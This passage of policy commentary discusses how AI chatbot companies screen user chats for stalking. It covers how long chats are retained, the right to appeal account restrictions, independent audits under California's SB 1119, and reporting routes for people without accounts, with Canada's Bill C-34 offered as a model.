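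The model law lets chats be kept for up to ten years, far longer than a stalking screen needs. The law also restricts profiling but exempts processing for "user safety", and a stalker's target often isn't a user. Lawmakers who wanted to allow screening for danger to other people would need to say so in the law, and should set a shorter limit on how long chats can be kept for it.

Several survivors' groups, including the California Survivor Coalition, endorsed the model law, so victims' advocates do not always want more surveillance. A woman who has escaped an abusive partner may have more to fear from a leaked chat history than most users do.

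A company that restricts a user's account should also let him appeal, and should normally tell him about the restriction and the reason for it. It could delay the explanation if it might reveal that the target had reported him, but it should set a date to review the delay so that it doesn't become permanent.

An outside auditor could check what users can't see. The California Senate's *SB 1119* would require annual independent audits of companion chatbot operators. To be useful here, an audit should sample the flags that reviewers dismissed as well as those they acted on, and check whether the company deletes its notes on time.

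None of these proposals clearly gives people without accounts a way to report a user who is stalking them. Bill C-34 offers a useful model, since it would require companies to assess users' reports of harmful content within 24 hours. A similar deadline for reports from people without accounts would have given Jane Doe an answer, or at least someone outside OpenAI to complain to if the company didn't respond.
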